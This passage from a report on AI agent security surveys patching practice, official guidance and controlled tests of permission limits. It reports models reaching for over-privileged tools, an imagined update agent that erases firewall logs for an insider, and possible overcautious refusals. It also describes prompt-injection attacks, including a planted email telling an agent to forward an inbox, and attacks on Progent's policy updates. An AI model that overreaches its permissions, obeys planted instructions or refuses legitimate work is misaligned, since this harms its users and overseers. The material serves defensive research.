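Each component needs a named owner who follows its advisories and has the authority to update it or shut it down. A shared mailbox isn't enough, because everyone may assume that someone else is reading it. The owner should also follow the project's announcements and issue list, since some flaws never get a CVE number and others get one late. When the owner changes jobs, someone else has to take over the component.

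Owners should remove components that nobody uses or maintains. Shi and colleagues' study of MCP servers showed that waiting for a fix is sometimes pointless. A small tool can go years without an update and still be sound, so owners should judge maintenance by whether anyone would fix a serious flaw if it were reported. When they remove a tool, they should also cancel its credentials, because anyone who copied them could otherwise still use them.

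Until a fix exists, the owner can restrict the vulnerable component by taking it off the internet, turning off the affected feature or giving the component a credential with fewer permissions. Each restriction needs a review date, or people will forget why it exists or remove it before the fix arrives.

If an attacker could have reached a component's credentials, the owner should replace them, even without evidence of theft. The owner should usually fix the flaw first, because an attacker who is still inside could steal the new credentials too. If someone is already misusing a key, the owner should cancel it immediately and accept the disruption. The old key's activity record may show what else the attacker reached.

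Finally, the owner should check that the corrected version is actually running and keep watching for further fixes, which both AgentCore and Langflow needed.

An agent could do some of this work, but it would need limits too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an imaginary update agent with permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. They also warn that an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

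### Updating at once or fixing versions

Installing every update immediately fixes known flaws sooner, but it also lets in any poisoned update, a release to which an attacker has added malicious code. Many teams therefore fix, or "pin", the exact version of each library and record a cryptographic fingerprint of its files. The build then rejects any files that don't match, but a pinned library keeps its known flaws until someone pins a version that fixes them.

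The six cyber agencies recommend keeping third-party components up to date and restricting agents to approved tools and versions. These recommendations are compatible if someone regularly reviews the approved versions, which otherwise gradually become outdated.

A common compromise is to wait before installing a new release, since other users may discover in the meantime that it is poisoned. But a strict seven-day wait would have been dangerous for owners of exposed Langflow servers, because the first recorded attack came 20 hours after the advisory.

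It makes sense to treat security fixes differently from ordinary updates, which can wait a few days. Before installing a security fix, the owner should confirm the release through the project's advisory, look at what changed, and run it in a sandbox without real credentials. If the vulnerable system is exposed, the owner can take it offline during these checks. An attacker who controls the project's account could also fake the advisory, so the sandbox test is still worthwhile.

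Users can't pin a remote MCP server to a fixed version, because its operator can change the code at any time. Surapani and colleagues recommend tying approval of a tool to its version and a fingerprint of its description, and reviewing the tool again when either changes. This would catch a tool whose description changes from reading files to reading and sending them. It wouldn't catch a hidden change to the operator's code, so the credential given to a remote server should allow especially limited access.

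### Official and expert guidance

Official and expert bodies mostly agree on these controls, but very little of their advice is mandatory:

| Source | Main proposals for agents | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, July 2026 | Ten principles, with tasks for developers, deployers and cloud platforms | Nobody |
| Six national cyber agencies, May 2026 | Separate identities, expiring credentials, a check on each request, isolation and human approval | Nobody; the guidance is advisory |
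| MCP authorization specification, July 2026 | Tokens for one server only, with small initial scopes | Developers who choose to conform |
| OWASP, an open community for software security | Checks before tool use, rate limits and caps on how far a failure can spread | Nobody |
| NIST | A general framework for AI risk, with work on agent identity and security under way | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule requires it |
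| EU AI Act | Logging, risk management and human oversight | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its ten principles cover most of the controls around the build agent, as well as testing before deployment, failures that spread among agents, and explanations that people can understand. Bengio and colleagues divide the work among developers, deployers, and cloud platforms. For least privilege, for example, they say agent developers should limit permissions to the current task, deployers should decide which actions need new authorization, and cloud platforms should provide isolated environments.

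The cyber agencies' joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on May 1, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Singapore Consensus is more open to letting agents earn autonomy by demonstrating reliability. Under the agencies' advice, an agent could repair the build of an internal test tool, but probably not the software that controls a power station. This caution seems sensible while evidence about real deployments is limited, although many companies are already giving agents more sensitive work.

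The MCP specification is more precise because developers have to write software that follows it. For example, a server must not pass a client's token to another service, which prevents one form of the confused deputy problem. The July revision also discourages dynamic client registration, the feature behind the most common type of flaw that Zhou and colleagues found. The feature remains available for compatibility, so those flaws won't disappear at once. Even a server that follows every rule secures only its connection to the client. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that authorization can involve several systems and organisations.

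NIST's work on agents is less complete. Bengio and colleagues report that NIST launched an initiative on agent standards in 2026 and plans further documents on security controls for AI systems. According to Surapani and colleagues, a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre calls for logs that agents can't tamper with.

The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties on logging and oversight cover only high-risk systems and take effect in stages. Surapani and colleagues note that a system used in a listed field, such as employment, isn't automatically high-risk, since some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt. An agent that ranks job applicants could well be high-risk, while one that repairs builds usually wouldn't be. The Act requires outcomes, such as traceable records, but lets providers decide how to achieve them.

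Bengio and colleagues describe least privilege as "not yet an enforceable regulation". They also identify tool supply chains and the safe retirement of agents as gaps. None of the agent guidance in the table sets patching deadlines, so organisations have to get those elsewhere. CISA's Directive 26-04 sets binding deadlines for US federal civilian agencies, but it covers software flaws in general.

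### Whether layered controls are too costly

A general-purpose agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a session, and people use it for tasks nobody planned for. Critics of layered controls can reasonably object that checking every call will slow the agent down, and that rules written in advance will block much of what makes it useful.

A simple firewall check takes microseconds, but Surapani and colleagues estimate that checking the task, the delegation and the source of each input may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 calls would add 20 seconds. That hardly matters in a half-hour repair, but it could burden a platform that runs thousands of agents at once. Human approval would take much longer, at 50 minutes if a developer spent 15 seconds on each of the 200 calls.

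One approach is to match the control to the risk of each action. Reading public documentation needs only a narrow credential and a log entry, while payments, deletions and software releases need approval. The sandbox makes this easier for the build agent. Most of the agent's 200 calls read files, edit the temporary copy or run tests, and simple rules are enough for these. Only a few calls, such as downloading a library or opening the pull request, affect anything outside the sandbox and need a fuller check.

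Sorting calls by risk creates new weaknesses. An attacker might disguise a dangerous call as a routine one, or send so many borderline calls that the slower checks can't keep up. Reusing earlier decisions would speed up the checks, but it brings back the problem of outdated approvals.

Pirch and colleagues found that securing the agents they studied took careful configuration and detailed knowledge that many users don't have. Surapani and colleagues point out that operators of tool servers have to build many of the checks, while the organisations that use the agents get much of the benefit. Safe defaults from agent developers and cloud providers would help, because customers wouldn't each have to design the whole system.

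For coding agents, the reply is fairly convincing, because developers already use version control, test environments and code review. Personal assistants are harder to sandbox because much of their work, such as sending email, changing appointments and buying things, immediately affects other people. An assistant can prepare drafts and use a low spending limit, but if its owner wants it to act freely across every account, these controls will either interrupt it often or leave much of the risk in place.

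## Controlled tests of permission limits and automated repair

In a controlled test, researchers know which tasks are legitimate and which requests are attacks. They can therefore count both the legitimate tasks an access limit blocks and the attacks it allows, although many tests count only one of these.

### Predicting which permissions a task needs

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tests whether software can determine which permissions an office task needs before an agent starts it. The test uses 600 written tasks for six departments of an invented company. Each task's label lists the minimum permissions it needs from a set of 15, which includes reading a database and sending email outside the company.

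Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and had it predict the permissions for the other 100. The system granted a permission only if the model predicted it and the department's role allowed it.

To measure the effect, Noyan gave each permission a weight for risk. Four permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all of them has a score of

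(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31.

| Limits in use | Average score removed | Share of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Department role only | 8.65 | 27.9% |
| Task prediction only | 26.11 | 84.2% |
| Both | 26.15 | 84.4% |

Adding role limits to task prediction changed the result for only two tasks, and in both the limits removed a permission that the task needed.

The 84.4% is a reduction from an agent that can do everything, which is a generous starting point. Compared with an agent that already has role limits, task prediction removed 78.3% of the remaining score. The measure also gives credit for every permission removed, including necessary ones, so a system that granted nothing would get 100%. With both limits on, an average of 4.85 points remained, of which only 0.53 was excess. The other 4.32 points were permissions that the tasks needed, so even a perfect system could have removed at most

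(31 − 4.32) / 31 ≈ 86%.

The system removed nearly all of the excess access, but also some that people needed. Of the 100 test tasks, 23 lost at least one necessary permission, 21 of them because of the prediction alone. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a system fit for real use should have fewer than 10% of tasks lose a necessary permission and a precision of at least 0.90 (roughly, nine in ten granted permissions being correct). No setting met both conditions. The sample is small, but the true rate of tasks losing a necessary permission is probably between about 16% and 32%, still well above the 10% limit.

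Noyan also tried Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, with six examples in its instructions. At comparable settings, Haiku withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. An organisation could choose between the models based on whether it is more concerned about interruptions or excess access.

Some of the errors occur because the permissions are too broad. Permission to read the database, which accounted for 34% of the weighted excess, covers both harmless and confidential tables. Granting access to the harmless tables therefore also grants access to the confidential ones, however accurate the model's predictions are. Noyan expects finer permissions to help more than a better model would.

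Rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as having both uploaded files and outside web requests, did poorly in this test. The rules changed nothing while the prediction worked. When Noyan removed the prediction, they reduced three departments' access by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both permissions in the pair. Blocking the second permission only when an agent tries to use it would avoid most of these refusals, but Noyan didn't test that.

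All 600 tasks were harmless, so the experiment can't show how the system performs under attack. The model reads the task description, and someone who could alter that description might gain more access. The model was also trained and tested on the same six departments, so it might make mistakes on tasks from a new one.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

An agent with limited access can usually still choose between tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measured which tools agents chose in 544 simulated tasks. Each task offers three less powerful tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job. In one task, the agent has to change the name of an employee's manager, using either the normal personnel system or a tool that writes directly to the company's database and skips the usual checks.

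The first call to each modest tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent has five turns. The researchers count a violation if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all three modest ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest rates, at 64.9% and 55.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only five tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after one modest tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

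General safety training didn't reliably reduce violations. After the model Ministral-8B was trained to refuse harmful requests, it became much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but its violation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at these violations worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

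The tasks are less ambiguous than real work. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that reviewers discarded any scenario in which it was unclear which tool had more privilege. In real work, this is often unclear. For example, one tool might read all the code in one repository, while another reads issue titles in every repository. Both are too broad for some tasks, and neither clearly has less privilege than the other.

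In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues repeated all 544 tasks on eight models and also counted how many tasks each model finished. They noticed that the original measure doesn't count a violation when an agent tries every modest tool once and then uses a powerful one, even though each modest tool works on the second call and the agent never needs a powerful one.

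The gap matters for judging labels that show how much privilege each tool has. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

| What the model was given | Powerful tool used too early | Finished without a powerful tool | Finished by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% | 96.0% |
| Privilege labels | 19.1% | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| An instruction to use the least privilege | 9.9% | 39.5% | 93.0% |
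| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% | 90.4% |

Privilege labels alone halved the violations, but mostly because the model tried all the lower-privilege tools before using a higher-privilege one anyway. The instruction reduced violations more, probably because it also advised the model to retry at the same privilege level. Labels with irrelevant information, such as a tool's usual response time, didn't reduce violations on any of the eight models, so the benefit came from the privilege information rather than the extra text.

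Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in 1.5% of tasks, the lowest rate of the eight models, but it finished only 19.9% of tasks. It usually tried each less powerful tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Many users would want that in a real outage, but a ranking by violations alone would put the model first without showing how few tasks it finished.

The rate for Llama 3.1 8B also differs between the two studies, at 55.9% in the original and 12.9% in the repeat. Differences in how the researchers ran the models may explain the gap, but its size is a reason not to rely on the exact rate for any one model.

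### Checking tool calls while an attacker interferes

Unlike the previous two tests, *AgentDojo*, a 2024 test environment, includes an attacker. It has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. Researchers put hostile instructions into material that the agent reads through its tools. They check whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it also carries out the attacker's.

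Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, used AgentDojo to test a policy check that changes with the task. (Tianneng Shi leads this team, and Yang Shi leads the one that counted flaws in MCP servers.) In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's weekly to-do email says. It works like this:

1. A language model writes an initial policy from the user's request. It allows the agent to search for that one email and do nothing else.
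2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the chat service Slack. The model proposes to add the tools for reading email and posting to Slack.
3. A separate program compares the old policy with the new one by formal logic. A policy that allows less takes effect at once, and one that allows more needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the policy narrows so that it can post only to that user.
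5. One of the recent emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The team also used Agent Security Bench (ASB), a similar set of tests with ten kinds of agent. This is how often attacks succeeded:

| Test and agent model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
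| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

The last two models already resisted most of the attacks, so an organisation with a similarly resistant model would gain far fewer percentage points from Progent than the GPT-4o results suggest.

The team reports that agents remained about as useful as before, with a marginal reduction for some models. They lost much less work than in Noyan's test, but the design is not the only reason. On AgentDojo, Progent let agents use common read-only tools in every task. It could also add permissions partway through a task, whereas Noyan's system had to predict them all from the opening request.

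In the main tests, Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% result therefore doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt, but these runs also didn't test Progent's main guarantee, that access can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo. That test assumed a reviewer who would notice a malicious recipient and refuse unlimited access to a payment tool, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Progent may make the reviewer's job easier, since only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

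#### Did the attackers adapt?

A defence can look strong just because the test attacks were written before it existed. NIST advises adapting tests of agent hijacking to the defence, and says repeated attempts may give more realistic results. Progent's policy updates are the obvious target. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the update step to loosen the permission limits.

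Progent tested three attacks of this kind. Two added text meant to get the policy model to allow the attacker's tools, and the third used an automated system that searches for effective attacks. Each raised the attack success rate only marginally, even when every expansion was approved. These tests are better evidence than a fixed list of old attacks. However, the people who built the defence also chose the attacks, and an outside team trying to break it might look harder for weaknesses.

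The tests also leave out attacks that never need a forbidden tool call. The team excluded two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent prefer a different, legitimate hotel, because an attacker who controls the hotel information could mislead a person just as easily. That is a fair reason not to count these attacks against Progent, but a successful attack would still lead to the user staying in the wrong hotel. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Hand-written rules stopped all of these attacks when the person writing them knew which tools to trust.

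#### Other ways to narrow tool calls

MiniScope, AgenTRIM and PAuth have the same aim as Progent but put the limit in different places. MiniScope uses the scopes that services already define. It arranges them by which ones include others, then calculates the lowest-weight set that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima* notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether there is always a single best set. If two sets tie, MiniScope's choice between them may be arbitrary from a security point of view.

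AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent can see at each step, so it can remove a dangerous option before the model chooses a tool. PAuth ties permission to the operations that a request implies. If a user asks to pay one person a certain amount, the agent gets permission for only that payment.

AgenTRIM's developers also tested it on AgentDojo, but ranking these systems by their scores would be unwise. Surapani and colleagues found no agreed criteria for evaluating them. Results on the same benchmark can also depend on the agent's model, the attacks researchers exclude, or the tools they allow from the start, as the Progent results show.

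### Security warnings in tool descriptions

Some MCP servers have unpatched flaws, and their users may not be able to change the code. Yang Shi and colleagues tested whether a better description of a tool could stop an agent from triggering such a flaw. Only 7% of the 1,856 tools they examined had a description with any security guidance.

SpellSmith first reads a tool's name, description and list of inputs. It estimates which sensitive operations the tool can perform, which inputs an attacker might control and what kinds of flaw could result. It then extends the description with a warning and instructions on which requests the model should refuse. Before each call, the model also reconsiders what the user wants and whether the inputs look dangerous. SpellSmith does not change the server's code.

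The researchers wrote 792 malicious prompts based on real flaws, covering 130 tools on 45 servers, and gave them to GPT-4o. This is the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Warning in the description | Without the self-check | With the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| A general warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| A warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| SpellSmith's own warning | 6.69% | 0.04% |

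With the full system, only about one of the 792 prompts ever succeeded. The self-check accounted for most of the reduction, since it cut the success rate to 2.19% without any warning.

Oddly, a warning about a flaw that the tool didn't have worked more than twice as well as a general warning about real dangers. Any specific warning may lead the model to examine the inputs more closely, which could reveal a command hidden in a file path. Or warnings may simply make the model more likely to refuse. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every prompt in it was malicious.

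The researchers report no test that sent harmless requests to the same tools and counted the refusals, so we don't know how often the model would refuse legitimate work. This matters a great deal for tools whose normal job looks risky. For example, a tool that runs commands is supposed to receive them, and an overcautious model might make it useless by refusing.

The paper's introduction mentions tests against adversarial attacks, but the results don't include any. The prompts used ten known methods of persuading models to misbehave, but none targeted the self-check specifically. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and other models may heed a warning more or less than it does.

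SpellSmith makes sense as a temporary measure until the server is patched. It can't stop attacks sent directly to the server, and its protection disappears if the user switches to an application that lacks the self-check or still has the old description. A patch that fixes the flaw protects every user of the corrected server, whichever model they use.

### Repairing MCP servers with an AI agent

If AI agents could write those patches, maintainers might not take so long. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software*, built the benchmark MCP-RepairBench from 60 real bugs in 25 projects. For each bug, the agent gets the original report and the faulty code. The researchers wrote a test of how each repaired program should behave and, where possible, added checks that the agent hadn't just deleted the broken feature or hard-coded the expected answer.

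They compared an agent designed for MCP software with a simpler one that used the same model and had the same limits on each attempt:

| Agent | Fixed on the first attempt | Fixed within three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for MCP, with feedback from the tests | 34 of 60 (57%) | 41 of 60 (68%) |
| Simpler agent | 18 of 60 (30%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

The better agent fixed 41 of the 60 bugs in three attempts. If it had a 57% chance of fixing every bug on each attempt, it would have fixed about 55, so some bugs were consistently too hard for it. Many of the remaining failures involved configuration, packaging, exact requirements for a response, or changes that had to match across several files.

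These totals cover bugs in general, so they don't measure how well the agent repairs security flaws. Taraghi and colleagues describe mostly ordinary failures, such as a server that advertises a tool differently from how its code handles it, or one that mixes log messages with its replies. Such bugs annoy users, but an outsider can't necessarily exploit them.

Security repairs are also harder to test than ordinary bug fixes. Testers can check an ordinary fix against the behavior described in the bug report, but a security repair also has to stop inputs that nobody has thought of yet. Markdownify's incomplete patch, for example, would probably have passed a test that used only the original attack.

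While it worked, the agent also received feedback from tests that somebody had already written. A maintainer may not have such tests for a new flaw, and writing a good one can be a large part of the job. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the test feedback and how much from the agent's knowledge of MCP.

Even so, fixing 57% of real bugs at the first attempt would save maintainers a lot of work, provided they review the results. Developers' own fixes for MCP bugs changed a median of 59 lines in two files, which a person can read fairly quickly. An agent could be most useful for projects whose maintainers reply to security reports but never fix the flaws.

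### Protection, lost work and realism

The percentages in these tests measure different things, so a larger reduction doesn't mean a better defence.

| Test | Protection | Lost work | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noyan's task prediction | 84.4% less weighted access | 23% of tasks lost a needed permission | Invented office tasks; no attacks |
| Privilege labels plus an instruction, Qwen3.5-397B | Early use of powerful tools fell from 38.4% to 2.9% | Finished tasks fell from 96.0% to 90.4% | Simulated tools; no attacks |
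| Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% | Marginal at most | Simulated accounts; some attacks adapted |
| SpellSmith, GPT-4o | Attack success fell from 56.61% to 0.04% | No test of harmless requests | Tools with real flaws; attacks not aimed at the self-check |
| MCP-RepairBench | 41 of 60 bugs fixed; security flaws not counted separately | Checks for damage to other features, where possible | Real bugs, repaired offline with ready-made tests |

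Progent has the best overall evidence because its developers measured attacks and legitimate work in the same environment and tried to get around their own defence. SpellSmith has the most impressive reduction, but its case for everyday use is the weakest because its drawbacks are unknown. Noyan's results are less favourable but more useful for planning a deployment, because they show a clear failure to meet a standard set in advance.

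Lost work deserves as much attention as attack success, because permission limits can disrupt any task but help only when something goes wrong. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and ten of them involve hostile text. At GPT-4o's rates on AgentDojo, about four attacks would succeed without Progent and probably none with it. If a different limit withheld a needed permission from 23% of the 990 harmless tasks, about 228 of them would stall.

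That trade-off could still be worthwhile if a successful attack would empty a bank account and a stalled task needs only one click from the user. But that many clicks could cause approval fatigue, and the limit would then offer much less protection than it did in the test.
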